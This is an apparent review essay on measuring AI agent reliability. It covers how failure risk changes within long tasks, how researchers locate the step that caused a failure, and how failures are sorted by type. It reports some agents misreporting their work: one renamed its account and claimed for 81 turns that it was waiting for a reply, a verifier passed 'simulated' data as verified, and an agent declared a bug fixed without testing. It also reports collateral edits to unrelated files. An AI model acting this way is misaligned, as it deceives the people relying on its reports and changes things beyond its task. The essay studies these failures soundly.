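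Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the rates differ between tasks in the right way. In Zhao's model, a pooled κ of 0.6 implies only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, which allows a falling, constant or rising hazard. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the Weibull fit to the pooled results gave κ = 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading models. The proofs are short and rest on standard results, so this part of the objection seems secure, and more data of the same kind would not answer it.

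METR's tasks differ a lot in difficulty, even at the same length. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by one AI system at one task and found that all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how hard each task is for AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly increases across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

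### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. The relevant statistic is pass^2, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed.

In the example above, an agent attempts each one-stage task twice. Both runs succeed on 81% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, so pass^2 is 53%. A single run at a two-stage task has the same success rate because, if the hazard within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to get through the same stage twice as to get through two stages in a row.

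If all tasks are equally difficult and the hazard really falls from 30% to 24% to 19% within each one, a single run still succeeds on 70% of one-stage tasks and 53% of two-stage tasks, so the curve is the same as before. But pass^2 on one-stage tasks is now 0.7², or 49%. Because the second stage of a task is easier than the first, an agent is more likely to complete one two-stage run (53%) than two one-stage runs (49%). If the hazard rose within each task, the reverse would be true.

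Results from real agents show clear signs that tasks vary in difficulty. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8). If every task were equally hard, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

Zhao takes the pass^2 rate at one task length and finds the longer length at which a single run succeeds equally often. If the longer length is exactly double the first, the hazard within tasks is constant. If it is more than double, the hazard falls as a task goes on, and if it is less than double, the hazard rises. Zhao expresses the distance between the two lengths in doublings, so a value of 1 means a constant hazard.

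He applied this to two releases of METR's data. TH1.0 has 170 tasks and TH1.1 has 228, and they share 155, so they are not independent tests. For no model in either release did the whole 95% interval lie above 1, in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. In other words, he found no sign of a hazard that falls within tasks. For many leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard:

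| Analysis | TH1.0: leading models entirely below 1 | TH1.1: leading models entirely below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times from timed attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in TH1.0, the estimate from different batches is 0.30 doublings, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.30 doublings, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task about 1.2 times as long.

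The TH1.1 result depends on where the human times came from. It disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times, and also when it keeps only tasks with estimated ones. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also move. Across all eligible models in TH1.1, the median is 0.66 doublings on the full set, 0.78 on timed tasks, and 0.98 on estimated tasks, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give.

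Zhao also describes a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that analyzed the same data differently. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in TH1.0 and 2.4 times shorter in TH1.1, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. This result points in the same direction as Zhao's, but it isn't independent evidence because both use the same data.

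### Assumptions the data cannot check

Reading these numbers as a hazard within tasks takes several assumptions, and Zhao lists them openly.

The analysis requires repeated runs of the same task to be independent. If a server problem hits several runs launched together, they will tend to fail together, which looks just like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with runs from different batches. His test for such correlation is weak, detecting it only 5% to 13% of the time in simulations with a correlation of 0.1. Correlation alone would have to be much larger, at least 0.57, to raise any of the estimates for the leading TH1.0 models to 1, but the data for that group cannot rule out a correlation that large.

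Zhao's method requires the mix of tasks that are easy or hard for their length to be the same at every length, and METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have changed that mix. The method also requires METR's log-logistic curve to be right, which is doubtful because Nguyen and Fithian predict held-out results better with a curve that has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao estimated the curve's shape from the data instead, every interval contained 1, so the result was uninformative.

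The biggest assumption in Zhao's calculation is that the first part of a long task is like a shorter task, so that, for example, the first 30 minutes of a 60-minute task can be treated as a 30-minute task. METR's data cannot test this because it never includes the same task at two lengths. Without the assumption, Zhao's result may instead be because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute.

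The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding and that he checked the results himself, so an independent reanalysis would be useful. The conclusion that horizon curves cannot show a falling hazard within tasks does not depend on any of these assumptions, but the evidence for a rising hazard depends on all of them.

### Varying the length of one task

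A controlled experiment can avoid the problem by varying only the length of one kind of task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of several common words. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, and every turn is equally hard.

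Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly, even if the total was already wrong.

That doesn't establish a rising hazard, because turn accuracy includes runs that have already gone wrong, while a stage hazard counts only runs with no earlier failure. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of each model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

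When the history contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to perfect. This condition is the closest to a stage hazard, the chance of failing at a stage after no earlier failures, and it shows the hazard rising for the smaller models. When the history contained errors, all of these models became less accurate, and accuracy fell further as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of models to make more mistakes after seeing their own. Most of the decline in the very large models therefore comes after the first mistake and is missing from a hazard profile, which covers only the first mistake.

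Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so it may be less of a problem for them. The task is also much simpler than real agent work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that deciding which steps in such records are correct is subjective.

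*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also varied the length of fixed tasks. It covers nine models, most of them now old, and 10,664 runs. In three of its four kinds of task, the model processes a stream of instructions, such as changes to account balances. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and has to inspect each one to find the next.

Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each combination of model and task. A geometric decline, in which the risk of a first error (the hazard) is the same at every step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations. Yet Mittal also says that the hazard rises, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. These figures again include runs that had already failed. If one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy falls even when the hazard is constant. For example,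 with a 10% hazard, 90% of runs are correct after one step and 35% after ten.

The chain task gives better evidence that the risk of failure rises, since the first eight hops of a 16-hop chain are the same sort of work as an 8-hop chain. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 hops. If the risk per hop were constant, it would have succeeded about 75% of the time (0.87²) with 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, when a constant risk would have given 44%. These rates are rough, since the published figures are consistent with only 15 runs per cell. Qwen2.5-7B, oddly, did better with 16 hops (33%) than with 4 (7%).

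Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks do not follow from the stated formula. The paper gives a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. This may be because Mittal projected success separately for each model and task, then averaged the results. Pairs of model and task with near-perfect steps would then keep the average up, which is again the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks.

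The two studies found opposite effects from shortening the model's history. In the running-total task, keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy because it removed old mistakes from view. In Mittal's streaming tasks, a shortened history made success rates fall faster as tasks got longer. Mittal suggests that the models lost useful traces of their earlier work. Both results could be right, because the running-total task requires only the latest total from the history.

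### Is the decline faster than geometric?

*Beyond pass@1* reports the largest of these experiments, with 23,392 runs. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by the estimated time a person would need, and had each model try every task three times in each of two harnesses.

One paper claims, based on two models, that success declines faster as tasks get longer than it would if the risk of failure stayed constant. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. The paper treats long tasks as about four times the length, so a constant risk would predict 0.758⁴, or 33%, success on them, but the model scored 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also fell below its prediction, for medium tasks.

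Their own table does not support the claim in general. These are the averages for all ten models in the simpler harness:

| | Short (up to 5 minutes) | Medium (5–30 minutes) | Long (30–120 minutes) | Very long (over 120 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Prediction from the short-task mean | – | 58% (0.763²) | 34% (0.763⁴) | – |

The mean for long tasks is 50.5%, well above the predicted 34%. That prediction is a little unfair because it averages the models' rates before taking the fourth power, and the models differ. Taking the fourth power of each model's rate and then averaging gives 46%, which is still below the observed mean. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than their own rates predicted. The claim has some support only between short and medium tasks, where six models fell below the geometric prediction, one of them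 by a fraction of a point.

The factor of four also favors the claim. Short tasks take people at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so a ratio based on human time would be at least six, which would lower the predictions further.

Khanal and colleagues explain the supposed extra decline by saying that an agent that makes one error is likely to make more. But if a single error is enough to fail the task, clustering the same number of errors in fewer runs makes the decline smaller, because more runs have no errors. In the example of easy and hard tasks, failures cluster on the hard ones, and 53% of runs survive two stages, compared with 49% without clustering.

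Success also rises slightly from long to very long tasks. This can happen because the groups contain different tasks. If the longer tasks were continuations of the shorter ones, success could not rise, because a run cannot complete four stages without completing the first two. Human time is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

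Longer tasks were also harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Failures at the first subtask don't measure risk later in a run, so this result fits better with long tasks in this benchmark having harder first steps than with errors building up, as Khanal and colleagues interpret it.

The paper's advice to split long tasks into short ones has the same weakness. The paper estimates that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 79.8% to nearly its short-task rate of 92.9%. But every segment has to succeed, and a two-hour task contains at least 24 five-minute segments. At 92.9% each, the chance that all 24 succeed is 0.929²⁴, or 17%. Splitting could still help if someone checks each segment and lets the agent retry, but short-task success rates don't show how much.

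### Within one task and across tasks

The evidence across tasks is fairly consistent. Agents complete long tasks less often than short ones, and in METR's data the success rate falls more slowly at long lengths than a constant hazard predicts. The pooled curve is enough to forecast how often an agent will complete a new task from the same kind of collection, whether the curve comes from a falling hazard or from a mixture. The forecast is most reliable near the 50% horizon, where the competing curves agree.

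Much less is known about how the hazard changes within a task. It rises for smaller models doing repetitive additions and apparently for some older models following a chain. Nobody has shown that it falls for any agent, and the direction is unknown for the open-ended work that METR measures. Developers need this kind of evidence to decide where to put a check or a restart, and they cannot get it from METR's curve.

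The mixing problem also applies to the hazard profile of a single benchmark, because the runs that reach later stages are a selected group. Running each task several times shows how much the tasks differ, which helps an evaluator estimate how much of a falling profile comes from this selection. Using the same runs to sort tasks into easy and hard and to compute the hazards would bias the result, so an evaluator should use a separate set of runs for each step.

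Zhao suggests cutting one task off at several points, so that each version is the beginning of the next longer one, and running every version repeatedly. This would settle more of the question. Adding errors on purpose, as the running-total study did, would show how much of any rise in risk comes from earlier mistakes.

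## Can the step that caused a failure be identified?

A hazard profile records the stage at which a run first missed a condition, but the mistake that caused the miss may have happened much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from TheAgentCompany that involves the renaming trick mentioned earlier. The agent had to ask a colleague where some code was stored and then copy it. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A checkpoint for the copied code would fail in this run, but that failure would not show that the agent had renamed its account.

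A false belief or a bad plan goes unnoticed until the agent does something a checkpoint covers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that in software work, a wrong decision at step 7 may surface only when later tests fail.

Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. They don't agree on what makes a step responsible.

### Three definitions

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the paper's notation, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with a correct action at step t. The decisive step is the smallest t for which Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

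*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails.

Wang and colleagues look for the origin, the earliest step at which the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure.

These definitions can lead to three different steps. In the following invented run, a team of agents has to find the price of a train ticket for a 12-year-old. Anyone under 16 pays half the adult fare.

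| Step | What happens | Chosen as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner writes that children over 10 pay the adult fare | Origin |
| 2 | The web agent opens the booking site | – |
| 3 | The web agent follows the plan, searches for an adult ticket and reports €40 | Decisive step |
| 4 | The checker, whose job is to compare the search with the task, approves the result, and the software sends it automatically | Point of no return |
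| 5 | The user receives the answer €40 instead of €20 | First failed checkpoint |

The failure originates at step 1, because the web agent acted on the planner's false rule. But suppose that even with a correct plan, the web agent would have forgotten to change the passenger type from its default, "adult", and the checker would have missed that too. Then correcting step 3 would prevent the failure, but correcting step 1 would not. Failure becomes inevitable only at step 4, because the checker could have caught the error after step 3.

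If the web agent would have followed a correct plan, the decisive step is step 1 instead. The record of the run is the same either way, so nobody can identify the decisive step just by reading it. Someone has to run the corrected version, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) is named for this requirement.

The formal definitions are also hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues correct one step, keep the steps before it, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every run, because no mistakes remain after it is corrected. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the agents continue from the corrected step. This is more useful, but agents behave differently each time, so a correction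 changes only the chance of success. Someone has to decide how large an increase is enough to say that the correction fixed the run.

It is also hard to identify the step that made a failure inevitable. Few failures are strictly inevitable before the final answer, because an agent with time left can often start again. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later, they blame the verifier, because its job was to catch such errors. This helps a developer find which safeguard failed, but it is less useful for explaining why the system needed that safeguard.

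Other studies define the step to identify differently. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "first unrecoverable failure", but its annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, whether or not it could have. In practice, their label is therefore close to the origin. *DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to choose among qualifying errors, with a preference for the one that most directly explains the failure. In one run, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* and the human annotators both identify step 16, although the chain of linked steps starts at step 12.

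### The first benchmark: Who&When

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs by teams of agents in a data set called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled for each question by a program called CaptainAgent. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer. The tasks are practical questions that require searching for and combining information.

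Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the records and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed. The labels are their judgements of what correcting a step would have done, and aren't based on reruns with the step corrected.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole record at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. These are averages over the two kinds of team, with and without access to the correct answer:

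| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. Even the best method was only slightly better than guessing at identifying the step, and methods that read the whole record did worse.

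These accuracies are now history. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer methods do much better on the same runs.

Later work has also raised doubts about the labels. Barke and colleagues found that the Who&When label for one run attributes the failure to an error that the orchestrator recovered from by switching from the web surfer to the file surfer. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, developers could not reliably identify the responsible step from the records. These contain what the agents wrote but not the full input they received. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels more generally as costly and often ambiguous.

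### Newer data and methods

Reported accuracies for finding the exact step now range from about 20% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the data.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, which has 220 failed runs with complete records, including every input an agent received. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

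AgentRx, a method from Barke and colleagues, writes rules based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the record of the run. It then checks each step against the rules and gives the list of violations to a language model, which picks the step responsible for the failure. In one example, an agent says a shop has 11 T-shirt options available, and AgentRx writes a rule that checks that number by counting the options in the shop's data.

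Liao and colleagues' method traces how information passed between steps, looks for unproductive loops, and selects up to four candidate errors. A model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed, without testing any of the corrections. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on thousands of labelled runs from another data set, TracerTraj.

| Source | Runs tested | Exact step found |
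|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 220 from TraceElephant | 30.3% |
| Barke and colleagues | 39 by a retail assistant | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues | 44 by Magentic-One, from Who&When | 36.4% |
| Barke and colleagues | 42 on cloud-service incidents | 82.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | 58 by Magentic-One, from Who&When | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 126 by CaptainAgent teams, from Who&When | 50.0% |
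| Jiang and colleagues | 790 from TracerTraj | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | 20.1% |

The highest figure, 82.5%, is for runs with a median length of three steps, where a random guess would often be right. GPT-5 found the step in 80.2% of these runs without AgentRx. On the other sets in the paper, AgentRx's best settings added 4 to 13 points to GPT-5's score alone. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced AgentRx with 115 annotated failures, reported a gain of 23.6 points over prompting a model directly. The smaller gains in the current version of the paper, which has 170 annotated failures, are a better guide to how much AgentRx helps.

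TraceElephant found that a more complete record makes the step easier to identify. A model that had the correct answer to the task and could search the complete record found the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it also re-run the system from suspected steps raised the 30% figure to 33%, or six more runs out of 220. Without the correct answer, the 30% figure fell to 26%.

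Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The model located the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, while a late error tends to produce an obvious contradiction or a crash. If so, automated attribution is least accurate for delayed failures, where it is most needed.

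Liao and colleagues' method scores highest on Who&When among the methods they compare, none of which was given the correct answers. Its lead is small on Magentic-One's runs, at 32.8% against the previous best of 29.3%, a difference of two runs out of 58. They used GPT-4o, the same model as in 2025, and three newer open-weight models scored lower with their method, so much of the improvement since 2025 comes from how the method organises the record. But some of it may come from matching the annotators' habits, since the method includes rules for deciding whether to blame, for example, the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out.

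Jiang and colleagues' small model found 63.3% of the failure-causing steps in TracerTraj but only 20.1% in Who&When, for which it had no further training. Accuracy on one data set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another. The model's predictions still helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the right step in 22.3% of Who&When runs without them and 43.5% with them added to its input.

Some published scores count any error a system finds, not only the one that caused the failure. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, report a localisation accuracy of 82% to 86% for a product framework from their company, Deepchecks. That is the share of flagged places that match any annotated error in TRAIL, a data set with 841 errors in 148 runs. In a run with six errors, a flag on any of the six counts as correct, and the framework doesn't have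 to identify which one caused the failure.

These results suggest that automated attribution can narrow the search but is too unreliable to replace reading the record. On long runs, current methods miss the labelled step about two-thirds of the time.

### Early origins and unused evidence

Wang and colleagues studied where errors start in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the collection behind MAST, a list of failure types. A separate instance of Claude annotated each run, reading it in full and filling in 38 fields under a written protocol. It gave the step or line for each event so that readers can check it. Wang and colleagues have not measured how well these annotations agree with human ones, and they expect a human check to change some of the labels.

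In the Who&When runs, the error that caused the failure came a median of 18% of the way through. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run's length. Most of these errors were either wrong decisions made with adequate information or facts and results that an agent had invented.

The researchers compared these origins with the decisive steps that Zhang and colleagues' experts had chosen. Claude did not use the human labels while annotating.

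| Origin compared with the human-labelled decisive step | Runs (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 37 |
| Same step | 40 |
| Later | 11 |

When the origin came before the decisive step, the median gap was three steps. Usually the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it, as in the train-ticket example. If correcting the plan would have rescued the run, the human label should have been earlier too, since the label in Who&When is meant to mark the earliest decisive error; if correcting it would not have helped, both labels can be right. Nobody has re-run these cases to find out.

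The disagreement is clearer in the 11 runs with a later origin. Wang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that in most, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure. Barke and colleagues had found the same problem in their example.

The two sets of labels were within one step of each other in 66% of the short CaptainAgent runs and 45% of the long Magentic-One runs. Both rates are well above chance. Guessing would come that close about 30% of the time in a CaptainAgent run of median length (nine steps) and 9% of the time in a Magentic-One run of median length (33 steps).

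Some runs may have no single decisive step. In 26 of the 95, a second, independent agent error also contributed to the failure. If each error was enough on its own to make the run fail, correcting only one would not have rescued it.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

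An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The orchestrator typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out most runs in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered. The 72% therefore shows that many failures were detectable from the record, but it doesn't measure how often agents overlook such evidence in general.

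Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards might have helped. They judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of runs. Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on the records and did not test any of the safeguards.

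### Crashes that look like agent failures

While annotating Magentic-One's runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator. The rejection stopped the team of agents, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

To count these cases, they searched the text of all 184 Who&When records with a fixed rule, so the count does not depend on a language model's judgement. The crash ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and none of the other 126. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied the final answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21.

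Those labels may still be right, since an agent may have made a fatal mistake before the crash. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, the orchestrator falsely believed it had downloaded a document, and a content filter blocked it much later. Their annotators attributed the failure to the false belief, while AgentRx wrongly attributed it to the filter. But calling an agent's mistake decisive implies that correcting it would have rescued the run, which can't be true if the filter would have stopped the team anyway.

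Barke and colleagues have a category that covers such crashes, for runs blocked by safety filters or by limits on outside access. They assigned it to nine of the 44 Magentic-One runs they took from Who&When. Their sample leaves out only 14 of the 58 runs, so at least 12 of the 44 must have ended in the crash, and at least three of those have a different label.

The crashes also affect conclusions drawn from totals across runs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods attributed more failures in Magentic-One's runs to the web surfer than to any other agent, as the human labels did. They took this as a sign that totals can be informative even when many individual labels are wrong. But a large share of those runs ended in a crash for which there is no label. A developer who relied on the totals might spend time improving the web surfer when changing how the system handles a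 rejected request would help more. Scores for attribution methods have the same weakness, because a method gets credit for naming the web surfer even when the filter ended the run.

Before asking which agent was at fault, evaluators can check for provider errors and for answers that no agent wrote. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting runs with these problems separately. These runs should still count as failures of the whole system, because a user would get a wrong answer either way.

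## How reliably can failures be sorted by type?

A developer who knows where a run went wrong still has to decide what kind of mistake it was. In the login example, the agent declared the bug fixed without running the tests. One reader might call that stopping too early, another bad checking, and both would be right. A chart of failure types adds up many such decisions, so its totals depend on the list of types and the rule for applying it, as well as on what the agents did.

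### Building a list

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, shows how researchers make a list of failure types. A team including UC Berkeley researchers published it in 2025 after studying seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. In each round, the team read records of the runs, grouped the mistakes, and defined each group. Annotators then labeled records separately, and the team revised the definitions wherever the annotators disagreed. The final list has 14 types in three categories.

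| Category | What it covers | Some of its types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | How the agents and their roles are set up | Repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | How agents communicate during the work | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | How agents check the result | Stopping before the task is complete, approving a wrong result |

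The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels that match, and pₑ is the share that would match if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it was measured after several rounds of revisions to the definitions. New annotators with only the written definitions might agree less.

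The MAST team then gave the labelling to a language model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites the model's accuracy against the experts as 94%, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 74%, which makes sense if the model answers yes or no for each type of failure and the answer is usually no. If the model and the experts each say yes about 15% of the time, a labeller that always said no would still be 85% accurate. The 6% of answers that differ would then mean that the experts did not find roughly one in five of the mistakes the model reports, and that the model misses about as many of theirs. With 14 answers per record, the average record would have nearly one wrong label.

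*Ask Your Advisor* studies agents that can consult a stronger model, and it uses a model to assign MAST types to their failures. Because the labeller came from the same model family as the advisor, the researchers checked 40 records by hand and agreed with its main type in 35 (87.5%). With so few records, the true rate could be from about 74% to 95%. The paper compares this result with MAST's 94%, but picking one main type out of 14 is harder than answering yes or no about each.

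### MAST on IT incidents

ITBench tests agents on IT operations, such as finding the cause of an outage. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 ITBench records from an agent built with Codex and run with three models. They say MAST was by then based on more than 1,600 records. The last two rows of this table come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to the same three models. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent found.

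| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure types per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that lose the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues conclude that Gemini typically fails through a single isolated mistake, while GPT-OSS-120B makes a small error early on that leads to others. The counts support only part of this. GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs do contain more types of mistake, but Gemini's still average 2.6 types each, rather than one. A count of types also doesn't show which mistake came first or whether it caused the rest.

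Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more useful, because a chart of failed runs alone would have made repetition look like a major cause of failure. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contain repeated steps, so repetition alone is not a sign of failure. An agent waiting for a service to recover may have good reason to query the same metric several times.

Incorrect verification, where the agent approves a wrong result, is the strongest predictor of failure in the study. Yet Sebin and colleagues list it as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. The rates in the table explain some of this inconsistency. If Gemini succeeds in about three quarters of its runs, using its mean recall as a rough stand-in, then about 17 failures and 11 successes out of 100 runs would contain incorrect verification. Roughly two in five runs with this mistake would therefore still succeed. For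 GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives a success rate of 7% for runs with this mistake, but that model fails most of the time anyway.

Incorrect verification is also linked to failure partly by definition. An agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it has verified incorrectly, whatever led to the wrong answer. With better checking, the agent might only have learned that it had not found the cause of the outage.

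The difference in lost conversation history is more convincing. The labeller never reported this mistake for Gemini, so it does not seem to report it at random. But even this result depends on the labels, and Sebin and colleagues report no check of them on these records.

MAST's categories also fit these runs badly. In 92% of Kimi-K2's failures, the agent acted against its own reasoning, which MAST classifies as inter-agent misalignment even though a single agent can do it. Sebin and colleagues widen the category to include communication with the environment. Someone who saw only the category totals could easily conclude that the agents had trouble working together.

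### One type or several

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assigns each failed run exactly one failure type, whereas MAST allows several. The benchmark has 1,600 everyday office tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet in a folder full of similar files. A run succeeds only if the required work passes its checks and every other existing file is unchanged. The five failure types are wrong output, collateral edit (a change to a file the task didn't concern), reaching the step limit, a loop of malformed actions, and an execution error.

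Many runs have more than one of these faults, so the result depends on which takes priority. The published success rates are enough to calculate how much this matters for collateral edits:

| | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, as a share of all runs | 50.8% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Required work passed, but another file changed | 10.1% | 16.8% | 10.7% |
| Required work failed, and another file changed | 7.4% | 24.5% | 39.1% |
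| Collateral edits as a share of failures, if counted only when the required work passed | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Collateral edits as a share of failures, if counted whenever they occurred | 34% | 54% | 56% |

Collateral edits make up a larger share of Gemini's failures than of EuroLLM's under the narrower rule, but a smaller share under the broader one. A developer comparing the two models could draw opposite conclusions from the same runs, depending on the rule.

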